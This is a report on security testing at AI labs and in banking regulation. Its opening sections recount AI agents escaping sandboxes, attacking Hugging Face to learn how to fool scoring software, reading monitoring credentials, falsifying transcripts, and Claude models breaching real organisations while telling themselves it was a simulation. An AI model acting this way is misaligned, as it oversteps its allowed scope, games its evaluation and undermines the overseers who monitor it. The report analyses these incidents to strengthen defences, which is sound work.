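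Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

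The investigators had generous access, including to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts and described those tools as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they had marked. They did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded or whether its planned fixes were adequate, so the account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

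### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were unaware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
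| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken control of a shared internal service | Staff rebuilt the service and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff read that Hugging Face had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A tool reported unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

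The most instructive decision for anyone who runs security tests came on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, when responders correctly traced the activity to a test and left it running. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Knowing the source may have reassured them, since people expect odd behaviour from a hacking test. They should have asked whether the activity was within the test's scope, because it wasn't.

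The repair in early July was too narrow because it closed only the route staff had found. Agents reached the internet again the day after the tests resumed, using previously unreported flaws. A retest of the repaired route would have passed. Before restarting, OpenAI needed to check what else the agents could reach from the same service, though even a careful search might have missed unknown flaws.

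The delay on 19 July also left time for 956 stored secrets to be read. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's timeline puts the reading of the secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. These are especially sensitive because an intruder who controls the monitoring may be able to hide from it. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

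OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### Why the isolation failed

The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the agents could use a shared internal service that had one. Isolation therefore depended on that service having no exploitable flaws. Many tests also shared one credential for the service, which makes activity hard to trace to a single test, just as a team's shared login makes it hard to trace to one person. A lab that wants to check its isolation should list everything the sandbox can reach, then everything those systems can reach.

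Incomplete clean-up made matters worse. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Responders at Hugging Face couldn't tell scattered test code from real malicious software, and rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to SANS, a security training organisation. A human red team can at least give responders a list of what it left and where.

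OpenAI also had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This probably overstates how well the software would do in the next incident, because OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the breach.

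### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. Willison (2026) relays that the review covered 141,006 test runs, and that six of these were involved in the incidents, four of them at the same organisation.

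Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that these models could reach the internet without defeating a barrier because a third-party test environment was connected to it by mistake. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration check before each run could have exposed the mismatch. A small program inside the sandbox would try to open a harmless outside page, and the run would start only if the attempt failed.

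The false assurance may have contributed to the harm. A letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress quotes Anthropic's account, in which Claude Mythos 5 recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if the environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Human and AI testers should therefore have explicit instructions to stop and ask whenever anything suggests that a target is real.

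The earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three victims hadn't noticed either. Casar argues in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring at the time, since the review began only after a competitor's disclosure.

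Reading a sample of transcripts would hardly have helped, because a random sample of 1,000 from the 141,006 runs had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. An alarm on the sandbox's boundary is a better control because any outside connection from an environment that should have none is a reason to stop the test.

Isolation can't be the only safeguard, however, because some tests need the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

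### What the two companies changed

OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for its riskiest workloads. RAND's SL3 similarly requires two layers of security for weights. OpenAI is also building a tool that can halt every test of a given kind at once, and writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

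Following this rule on 19 July would have stopped the tests by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. It might not have helped on 27 June, when the responders knew the alert was real but judged that the activity did not justify stopping the test. Under the rule, out-of-scope activity should therefore be enough to stop a test, even if its source is known.

Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company also planned to change its containment and monitoring, set new rules for outside testers, and move 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has added a hacking task deliberately misconfigured to have no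 permitted solution, which can show whether a model stops or looks for a forbidden one.

### When AI agents play the attacker

OpenAI and Anthropic were measuring what their models could do, so their incidents don't show how often a lab would detect insider theft. Like insiders, though, OpenAI's agents started inside the company's network with a valid credential. OpenAI also plans to have AI agents attack its security controls continuously, so the same problems could arise in a test of insider defences. Written rules and the prospect of jail help restrain human testers, but an agent may break a rule even when it recognises it.

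Some of OpenAI's agents refused to take part in the attack. Others noted that it was probably outside their task but carried on. The UK AI Security Institute measured how often models took out-of-scope or prohibited actions in its cyber tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* gives rates of 12.6 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At 12.6 percent, the chance of at least one such action in 20 independent runs is about 93 percent. Most of these actions may have been harmless shortcuts within the test, but a lab should plan for an agent that tries to leave the agreed scope.

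A lab therefore has to enforce the test's scope technically as well as write it down. The attacking agent needs the same narrow, expiring credential as any other agent and should not be able to reach real secrets. The lab should start with one agent and confirm that the stop command works before adding more, because a control team cannot supervise 1,200 attackers at once.

The agent also needs an acceptable way to fail. The 198 ExploitGym problems that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 22 percent of the 898 problems, but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent told to copy a decoy file may behave the same way if the defences are good. The instructions should count "the control held" as a success, and the scoring should reward an agent for reporting it.

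Control teams should also keep records that the agent cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reached its scoring and monitoring software. Both findings can be true if OpenAI kept a separate record, which a lab needs in order to trust the results of such a test.

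The rules of engagement should also cover the prompt. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not disclose the exact prompt it gave the agents. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in its products could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Such instructions may also make an agent attack less persistently, so a lab has to balance safety against realism. It should at least confirm that the chosen safeguards are on. The security company Xbow forgot to switch on its guardrails in a lab test, and its agent stole credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace.

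Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that models without safeguards also tempt human insiders. An employee could use a model prepared for a security test to carry out a real attack. The lab should restrict access to the model and withdraw that access after the test.

Outside testers can also examine the software that watches AI agents. In March 2026 METR tested Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found weaknesses, some of which have since been patched. METR judged that none of them severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

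### Fairness to the people in the test

Most employees involved in a covert test have not agreed to take part, and privacy and labour law limit what a lab may record about them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of a man whose employer had read his messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand. In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say in technical systems that monitor staff behaviour. A lab with offices in several countries should have a lawyer who knows the local rules check each test design before anyone collects data.

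Some tests tempt people to do wrong. RAND's 2024 benchmark includes occasional integrity tests of employees at SL4. In the harshest version, a fake spy would offer a researcher money for a file. If she accepts, the lab still doesn't know whether a real spy would ever have approached her, and the test may have been the only such temptation of her career. If she refuses, she may have guessed that it was a test. Other employees will hear about it, and may be less willing to report a real approach to people who might have staged it.

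The simulations described earlier are fairer, because a volunteer plays the wrongdoer and everyone else only does their normal work. The volunteer must be free to refuse, so her manager shouldn't be the one to ask. Even ordinary phishing tests can go too far. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy apologised for one that had promised staff a holiday bonus.

An employee who approves a suspicious request during a test has exposed a weak control but has done nothing dishonest. The lab should record the failure without her name and keep it out of her personnel file. If managers punish people for failing tests, employees will learn to hide their mistakes, including those made outside tests. The rules should also cover what happens if testers find evidence of actual theft. The safest course is to stop that part of the test and hand the evidence to investigators, because testers who keep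 looking could spoil it.

A simulated theft can cast suspicion on people who had no part in it. If the volunteer uses a shared computer, analysts may suspect the next person who logs in. Adding invented records of theft to a real employee's logs is riskier, because someone may find them later and not know they are false. A lab should use invented accounts where it can, label the false records, and remove them after the test. The control team should step in before anyone confronts or suspends an uninvolved employee, and the lab should then tell that person what happened. Ordinary monitoring carries the same risk, because many of its alerts point to innocent people.

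A whistleblower who collects documents about a safety failure and sends them to a regulator may look much like a thief to monitoring software. A lab that tests whether its software catches people who contact journalists or regulators also improves its ability to catch whistleblowers. Employees who suspect this may keep quiet about dangers the public needs to know about.

A lab should keep monitoring documents, because a thief could take trade secrets and claim a public purpose. To protect whistleblowers, it can leave contacts with regulators out of its test scenarios and give employees a reporting channel that the security team can't read. If an alert involves documents about safety or misconduct, someone independent of the managers concerned should review it before those managers learn the employee's name. Alerts about model weights and passwords don't need this special handling, since a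 whistleblower is very unlikely to need to send out either to show that a lab has acted badly.

### How much to tell staff

Security teams have good reasons to keep a test secret. Defenders who expect a test, as they do in a purple-team exercise, can't show how they perform on an ordinary day. An insider who knows the dates could also steal real files during the test and claim to be the test volunteer.

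Employees who don't know that tests happen can't consider the privacy rules or object to them. If they discover a secret programme, they may suspect that it has other purposes. Complete secrecy also makes it harder for an innocent person under investigation to understand what is happening.

A lab can largely address both concerns by announcing the programme and keeping the details of each test secret. Staff should know that covert tests occur, what data the testers may collect, how long they keep it, and that failing a test won't lead to discipline. They don't need to know the date, the scenario or who the volunteer is. Some people will be more alert all year, which makes the tests a little less realistic but is also a benefit.

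A greater danger is that staff dismiss a real theft as a test. The lab should tell analysts to treat every alert as real and contain the activity first. If a suspect says she is part of a test, the analysts should call the control team on a number they already have and keep her access suspended until the team confirms it. The control team can test this too, by having the volunteer make the claim early and recording whether the analyst checks it.

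## Recording and fixing findings: the banks' threat-led tests

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union order large banks to undergo covert test attacks, then follow the repairs, often for months. Their published rules specify who records each weakness, who has to fix it and who checks the fix. AI labs disclose almost nothing about this part of testing.

### Three related schemes

In threat-led penetration testing, hired testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular organisation. British regulators have run a scheme of this kind, CBEST, since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can request a test as part of ordinary supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one.

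The European framework is TIBER-EU, short for threat intelligence-based ethical red-teaming. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most important financial firms to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which closely follows TIBER-EU's method.

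The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* announced a revision in February 2025 that brought the framework into line with these rules. In November the ECB adopted TIBER-EU for the large banks it supervises. DORA sets the requirements, and TIBER-EU adds practical guidance on meeting them. According to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*, the ECB thinks firms would find it hard to run a test from the DORA standards alone.

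### Choosing the targets and the attackers

A DORA test starts when the responsible authority notifies the bank. The bank writes a document listing all its critical functions, such as processing payments, and has to explain why it leaves any out of the test. For each function it includes, it names the supporting systems and sets the testers goals called flags, such as reaching the system that releases payments. The bank's management body and the authority both have to approve the document. Under CBEST, the regulator proposes the services to test and the bank then suggests the systems.

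These rules make it harder for a bank to leave out a system it knows to be weak. A lab's critical functions might be storing model weights, training models and serving them to customers. Under the same rules, a security team that wanted to leave out the research cluster because an interruption would be expensive would have to write down that reason, and the board could decide whether to accept it.

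Next, an outside intelligence company searches for what an attacker could use against the bank, including leaked passwords, software with known flaws, revealing posts by employees and ways into the buildings. In Europe this usually takes about four weeks. The company then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. The intelligence report must include attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability. At a lab, these could be stealing weights, changing a system prompt without authorisation and disrupting a training run.

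The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* advises firms always to discuss scenarios involving a malicious insider. The testers and the firm agree what access the simulated insider should have, and may use real user profiles, live devices and the help of staff. The volunteer in the decoy-weights simulation has the same role as this simulated insider.

Under DORA, an outside red team must have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The Council of the European Union's *Cover Note* (2025) reports that a consultation on the draft rules drew 111 responses, and that many respondents thought the requirements too strict because so few firms could meet them. The final version is more flexible. Labs may find it even harder to hire testers, because the testers must also understand AI training systems.

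Under DORA, banks classed as significant may use only outside testers. Other financial firms may use their own staff if the authority agrees, but they must hire outsiders at least every third test. In-house testers must have worked for the firm for at least a year. They know the systems better than a contractor would, but may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues.

### The control team and the covert attack

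The control team should be as small as possible. In CBEST it consists of senior people at the top of the chain through which staff report incidents, usually with one expert for each system. The regulator must approve any change in its membership. Their position means that these people hear about any detection before the bank calls the police or shuts down an important service. But they may also be responsible for the defences under test, which gives them a reason to want a good result. The testers must therefore tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of warning its defenders, leaving out vulnerable systems or pressing testers to soften the report.

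The attack takes place on live systems and, under DORA, lasts at least 12 weeks. Testers report to the control team and the authority every week. Twelve weeks is long enough to test slow theft properly, since an insider could move about 9 terabytes in that time at the 10 Mbit/s limit in the earlier example.

If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or information about the network. This lets them test the later defences even if they can't get past the first one. The report has to list every leg-up, because reaching a flag with a login they were given doesn't show that the testers could have got in without it. In an insider test, the starting access is realistic, since an employee would already have it.

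If the defenders notice the attack, the control team proposes a way to continue it in secret. If that is impossible, the authority can allow a limited purple-team exercise as a last resort. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it threatens to cause damage. The previous section covers the rules of engagement that these decisions depend on.

### Reports, replay and attestation

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders that it was a test. The testers and defenders each write a report, then replay the attack together, going through what the testers did and what the defenders saw and did in response. They also hold a purple-team exercise on the weaknesses they found and, where relevant, on anything the testers had no chance to try.

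The table shows the main documents in a DORA test.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives or approves it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project charter | The bank | The authority validates it | 3 months after notification |
| Scope specification | Control team | Management body and authority approve it; testers and intelligence company then receive it | 6 months after notification |
| Threat intelligence report | Intelligence company | Control team receives it; authority approves it | Before the testers write their plan |
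| Red team test plan | Testers | Control team and authority approve it | Before the attack |
| Red team test report | Testers | Control team, which passes it to the defenders and the authority | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
| Blue team test report | Defenders | Control team, which passes it to the testers and the authority | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| Summary of findings | The bank | The authority approves it | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both team reports are complete |
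| Remediation plan | The bank | The authority, and the bank's supervisor if that is a different body | Same as the summary |
| Attestation | The authority | The bank | No fixed date |

Separate reports from the testers and defenders are useful because each team has facts the other lacks, such as when the testers copied a file or when an alert reached the defenders. For every step the testers describe, the defenders list what they detected and the matching log entries. Each team also analyses why the successful attacks worked, so the bank can see any disagreement about the cause before choosing a repair.

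If everyone uses the full time allowed, the authority receives the remediation plan at least 18 weeks after the attack ends. By then, the testers would have known about a flaw found in the first week of a 12-week attack for about 29 weeks. The bank can start repairs much sooner, and for a serious flaw it should. During CBEST's intelligence phase, the intelligence company must report any major vulnerability to the control team at once, and the bank may fix it immediately. The testers can then simulate the flaw during the attack as if it were still open. A lab could extend this rule to flaws found during the attack itself, so that it can repair them quickly and keep the test realistic.

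CBEST's paperwork is faster. The testers usually deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing the test, and the closing phase takes about four weeks. In those two weeks, they also assess how well the bank detects and responds to attacks. The bank can't edit this assessment before the regulator sees it. A whole CBEST project takes 9 to 12 months on average.

The attestation records the dates of the test, the functions in scope, the length of the attack, whether any of the testers were in-house and which documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to include any findings or a grade. A bank could lose every flag and still receive an attestation, because the document concerns how the bank carried out the test. If labs adopt similar attestations, their customers shouldn't take one to mean that a lab is secure.

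### What the latest British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, summarises 13 assessments in which testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. It doesn't give the number of attempts, the share that defenders detected, or the number of firms with each weakness, so readers can't tell how good the defences were overall or which weakness was the most common.

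Many of the weaknesses resemble those that CISA found. Some firms had badly configured or unpatched systems, and some left sensitive stored data without strong encryption. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and administrator and service accounts had more access than necessary. Some firms did not separate their development systems from those customers rely on. This would be a serious weakness at a lab too, since researchers need freedom to experiment on development systems but rarely need to alter the systems customers use.

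Poorly tuned monitoring made early detection less likely, and some firms were poor at detecting data leaving their systems. Attackers could hide in traffic that looked legitimate, or open outbound connections from devices that nobody monitored. Some helpdesks asked callers for little or no proof of identity. A lab can test its own helpdesk by asking a volunteer to call and request a new login for one of the invented accounts described earlier.

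Malicious insiders were among the attackers testers imitated most often, along with state-backed groups and organised criminals. The findings are not broken down by type of attacker, so they can't show whether banks catch insiders less often than outsiders.

### A complete finding from an AI lab

DORA requires the remediation plan to describe each weakness, its underlying cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the expected completion date. The plan must also cover the risk of leaving the weakness open and, where relevant, any risk the repair creates. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Remediation Plan Template* (2024) is for a related scheme open to more firms.

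The finding below applies the same approach to an invented test at an AI lab. In the test, a volunteer copied 700 marked training records to a cloud account. The control team owned the account, but the lab's systems treated it as an outsider's.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The alert for large transfers came 31 hours after the copy. The target is 1 hour. |
| Evidence | Storage log showing the copy from 10:00 to 10:04 on 9 March; list of marked records that arrived in the outside account; alert dated 17:00 on 10 March; settings of the alert rule; a hash of each file |
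| Failed control | Alert for large transfers out of the training data store |
| Underlying cause | The store sends its logs to the monitoring system at midnight, and the alert rule runs once a day at 17:00. Different teams set the two schedules, and nobody is responsible for the total delay. |
| Severity | High |
| Interim measure | From 12 March, block transfers from the store to any account not on the lab's approved list |
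| Permanent repair | Send the logs continuously and run the rule every 15 minutes |
| Owner | Head of security monitoring, with authority over both schedules |
| Deadline | 11 April, 30 days after the lab confirmed the finding |
| First retest | 6 April: alert after 7 hours. Failed. |
| Second retest | 10 April: five transfers, alerts after 6 to 17 minutes. Passed. |
| Closure | An internal auditor checked the evidence and closed the finding on 12 April |

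The evidence should let someone who took no part in the test work out the 31 hours. That requires a record of when the copy began and when the alert arrived, and proof that the clocks on the two systems agree. The hashes reveal any later change to the files. The record need not include the volunteer's name, which the control team can keep separately.

Of the 31 hours, 14 passed before the logs were sent at midnight and another 17 before the rule ran. That total is close to the average of 29 hours for copies made at random times of day. The delay would range from 17 hours for a copy made just before midnight to 41 for one made just after.

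The alert was late because the logs arrived only at midnight and the rule ran only once a day. Recording the cause as "slow alert" and telling one team to fix it would have left part of the delay in place. Running the rule every 15 minutes would have cut the delay only to about 14 hours, and sending the logs continuously would have cut it to 7 hours. The first retest failed because the rule still ran once a day, although the team in charge of the logs had finished its part. The lab needed one owner for the whole delay, since each team could meet its own schedule while the alert missed its target by more than a day.

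Severity should depend on how much harm the weakness could do, how many people could use it and whether other defences would limit the damage. The training records were valuable and hundreds of researchers could have copied them with their normal access, so the lab rated the finding high. It decided against critical because the logs correctly identified the account and the store held no model weights. The lab should write its severity scale before the test, because otherwise managers may pick a convenient deadline and then choose a rating to match.

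Even a perfect alert would not have stopped this theft, because the copy took four minutes. An alert within an hour would let the lab suspend the account and prevent further copying, but the block on unapproved accounts keeps the records inside the lab. If researchers can work with the block, the lab should keep it after the alert is fixed. The control team had to put its own account on the approved list for the retest, because the block would otherwise have stopped the copy and left the alert untested.

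Five successful alerts show that the daily schedules no longer cause the delay, but they are too few to show that the alert will always work. The lab can test the alert further by automatically transferring a small batch of marked records every week.

### Accepted risks and overdue fixes

Some repairs aren't worth making or can't be made soon. Suppose a supplier of training data can receive corrections only through its own cloud account, so the lab has to put that account on the approved list. An insider with access to the account could use it to take records out. The lab can accept this risk for a while, but it should write down what weakness remains, what harm could follow, what it will do in the meantime and when it will stop accepting the risk. An analyst might check every transfer to the supplier each day until the lab has a safer connection.

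The person who accepts a risk should have the authority to fund the repair instead. That person should never be the one responsible for the repair, who could accept the risk just to avoid unwelcome work. The limits below are invented.

| Severity | Time to fix | Who may accept the risk or extend the deadline | Longest acceptance before a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 7 days | A board committee | 30 days |
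| High | 30 days | The chief executive, who informs the board | 90 days |
| Medium | 90 days | The head of security | 6 months |
| Low | 180 days | The head of the department that owns the system | 1 year |

When a fix is overdue, the lab carries the same risk as if it had accepted it, but nobody has made that decision. The owner of the fix should therefore ask the person who could have accepted the risk for an extension, explaining the delay and whether the interim measure still works. A request for a second extension should go one level higher. The record should keep the original deadline, because a fix that meets its fourth extended deadline may be a year late.

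Lowering a finding's severity is another way to avoid a deadline, so any change to severity needs the same approval as an extension. The lab should also report overdue fixes by severity. Otherwise, if it completes 36 of 40 repairs on time, it can report a 90 percent on-time rate even if the other four include its only critical finding.

Banks have to explain delays to someone outside the firm. The Bank of England follows each CBEST remediation plan for 6 to 12 months or longer, and the bank must formally confirm when each action is complete. The 2025 findings also advise firms to check that a repair works in practice and has reduced the risk, with risk managers and internal auditors overseeing the work. A lab could have its internal auditors report directly to a board committee. This is weaker than supervision by a regulator, because the lab still employs the auditors, but it is better than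 letting the security team close its own findings. At the infrastructure operator in CISA's 2024 report, leaders had given low priority to a known flaw in a web server. If they had been required to accept the risk in writing, with an end date, they would at least have had to reconsider it.

### Who should see the report

A report detailed enough to help engineers repair a system would also help a thief. The sample finding reveals which store has slow alerts and when the rule runs. Until the repair is complete, the lab should protect the finding as carefully as a password, especially in insider tests, because someone who receives the report may be the next insider to attack.

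The regulators limit who sees these details. In CBEST, nobody in the bank outside the control group may see the final intelligence reports until the process has ended. Before sending documents to the regulator, the bank removes names, network addresses and other technical details that the regulator doesn't need, though the CBEST guide warns against unnecessary redaction. Under the European Commission's rules, the defenders receive the testers' report so that they can learn from the attack. The authority's test managers can ask for a version of the report without sensitive information.

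A lab can prepare several versions of the same finding.

| Version | Readers | What the sample finding would include | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal report | Control team, auditors, and repair owners for their own findings | Everything in the table above | A leaked copy shows a thief where to look |
| Redacted summary | The board, other staff, customers or the public | "An alert for data transfers missed its one-hour target. The lab has repaired and retested it." | Readers can't check the claim or repeat the test |
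| Confidential exchange | Security teams at other labs | The split between two teams, the way to test for it and the kind of repair, without system names or times | Other labs may recognise the source, or a recipient may leak it |

The lab should keep the findings' severity, their number and the number still open in the public summary unless these would identify a weakness. If it publishes only its successes, readers learn little more than they would from an advertisement. A short delay, until the lab has retested a repair, makes the details less useful to an attacker, although they may still describe a weakness at another lab.

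Confidential exchange may offer the best balance for a finding like this one. Other labs probably have separate teams for logs and alerts too, and each could check its total delay in an afternoon. But a lab has to trust its competitors not to use the information against it. An intermediary can collect the findings, remove identifying details and send out the common lessons, as the regulators do in Britain. AI labs are harder to keep anonymous because there are few of them, and an unusual piece of equipment or the date of a test might identify one.

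British regulators gradually shared their findings more widely. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021) was a letter giving the year's findings to the senior managers responsible for cybersecurity. Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* reports that only participating firms had seen the results before the 2023 release. The regulators published the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* to make the lessons available to the whole financial sector. The published findings still name no firm and contain few numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether any particular bank has improved.

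### Whether the tests become a ritual

A bank can meet every deadline and still learn little if it chooses safe targets, hires testers it knows will be gentle and fixes only the exact flaws they report. A test also shows only how good the defences were at the time, whereas the Bank of England, in its 2025 findings, called good security habits "a continuous effort". DORA requires at least one test every three years. That is a long gap for a bank, and it matters more for a lab that may replace much of its training infrastructure in that time.

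The results partly support the critics. FIN.'s *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* reports that gaps in basic defences remained ten years after CBEST began, and the 2025 findings again describe some gaps as "foundational". American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* comments that such gaps persist even in some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions.

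The regulators say CBEST is "not a pass/fail test", so a bank has less reason to hide its weaknesses, and the regulator concentrates on the repairs. The European rules also describe the test as a learning exercise. They strongly encourage authorities not to let the people managing a test supervise the same bank during the test, which should make the bank's staff more willing to speak openly. The British regulators also urge banks to change testers from one CBEST to the next, and will ask those that don't to explain why. According to the 2025 findings, quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place.

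These precautions are sensible, but the published results don't show how well they work. Recurring weaknesses don't prove that the tests fail either, because each year's findings may come from different firms, and a bank that fixed everything after its own test would not appear in the next year's results. To settle the question, the regulators would need to publish how often a bank has the same weakness in two successive tests.

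A lab can calculate its own figure. It should compare findings by underlying cause, because labs often fix the exact flaw but leave its cause in place. If a later test found that prompt changes also took a day to raise an alert, again because two teams kept separate schedules, the lab should count that as a repeat. Suppose 8 of 20 findings in the second test have a cause that the lab had supposedly removed after the first. Then 40 percent of the findings are repeats, and the lab's repairs were too narrow even if it closed every earlier finding on time.

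## What AI rules require labs to test and report

None of the main AI rules in the European Union or the United States specifies a security test as precisely as DORA does for banks. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because companies that follow it have to run red team exercises and check their defences against insiders, though they choose how and how often. The American state laws mostly require a lab to publish a safety policy and keep to it.

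### Which attackers the EU code covers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to meet this duty. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include "insider threats" and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The company must also consider its models' current and likely future capabilities.

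The Code doesn't specify how much access or skill the insider should have. Anthropic's standard excludes insiders who can request access to model weights, and it isn't clear whether a Security Goal with the same exclusion would be acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, would have to decide.

A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. It makes less sense for sabotage, because a model with a hidden backdoor can harm its users even if better models are freely available.

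### What the security appendix requires

Many of the measures in the Code's security appendix resemble RAND's. A company should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and be alerted if anyone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage. It should check at least every six months which people and programs have access, and limit how much data can leave through the software that reads the weights.

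The measures specific to insiders include background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, and training in recognising and reporting threats. The company should also check training data for signs of tampering. The appendix also counts a model that copies itself out or sabotages other work as an insider, so it requires sandboxes around models. It has no specific measure for system prompts, so a company could adopt everything on the list and still be vulnerable to an unauthorised change like the ones at xAI.

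The appendix also requires "frequent red-teaming" of network and physical access, and "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check the defences against insiders. It doesn't set a minimum number of tests or specify how long they should last or what methods to use. Outside security reviews are for cases where "internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that trusts its own security team may decide it doesn't need them.

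The appendix doesn't explain what an integrity test involves. The term could cover a fake bribe, which mostly tests one employee's honesty and has the problems described earlier. But a company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose, if it justifies the change. A simulated theft by a volunteer should qualify, because it tests the defences directly.

The AI Office gets this information from a Model Report, which it normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the Security Goal, the security measures and how they meet the goal. The company may remove information only if national security law requires it. The company usually has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The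 reporting rules don't expressly require the results of the company's own red team exercises or integrity tests, although a company that left out a serious failure would find it hard to defend its explanation of how its measures meet the goal later.

The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for each part of managing risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's department for digital policy, distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For the theft of weights, the head of infrastructure might own the risk while an internal auditor provides assurance that the defences are effective, so that nobody is judging their own work.

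### What signing changes, and what the Commission can do

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the AI Act but can show compliance through other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For companies that do sign, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The main practical benefit of signing is knowing in advance what the AI Office will look for.

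The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be wrong, because the press had already reported the requests on 26 August.

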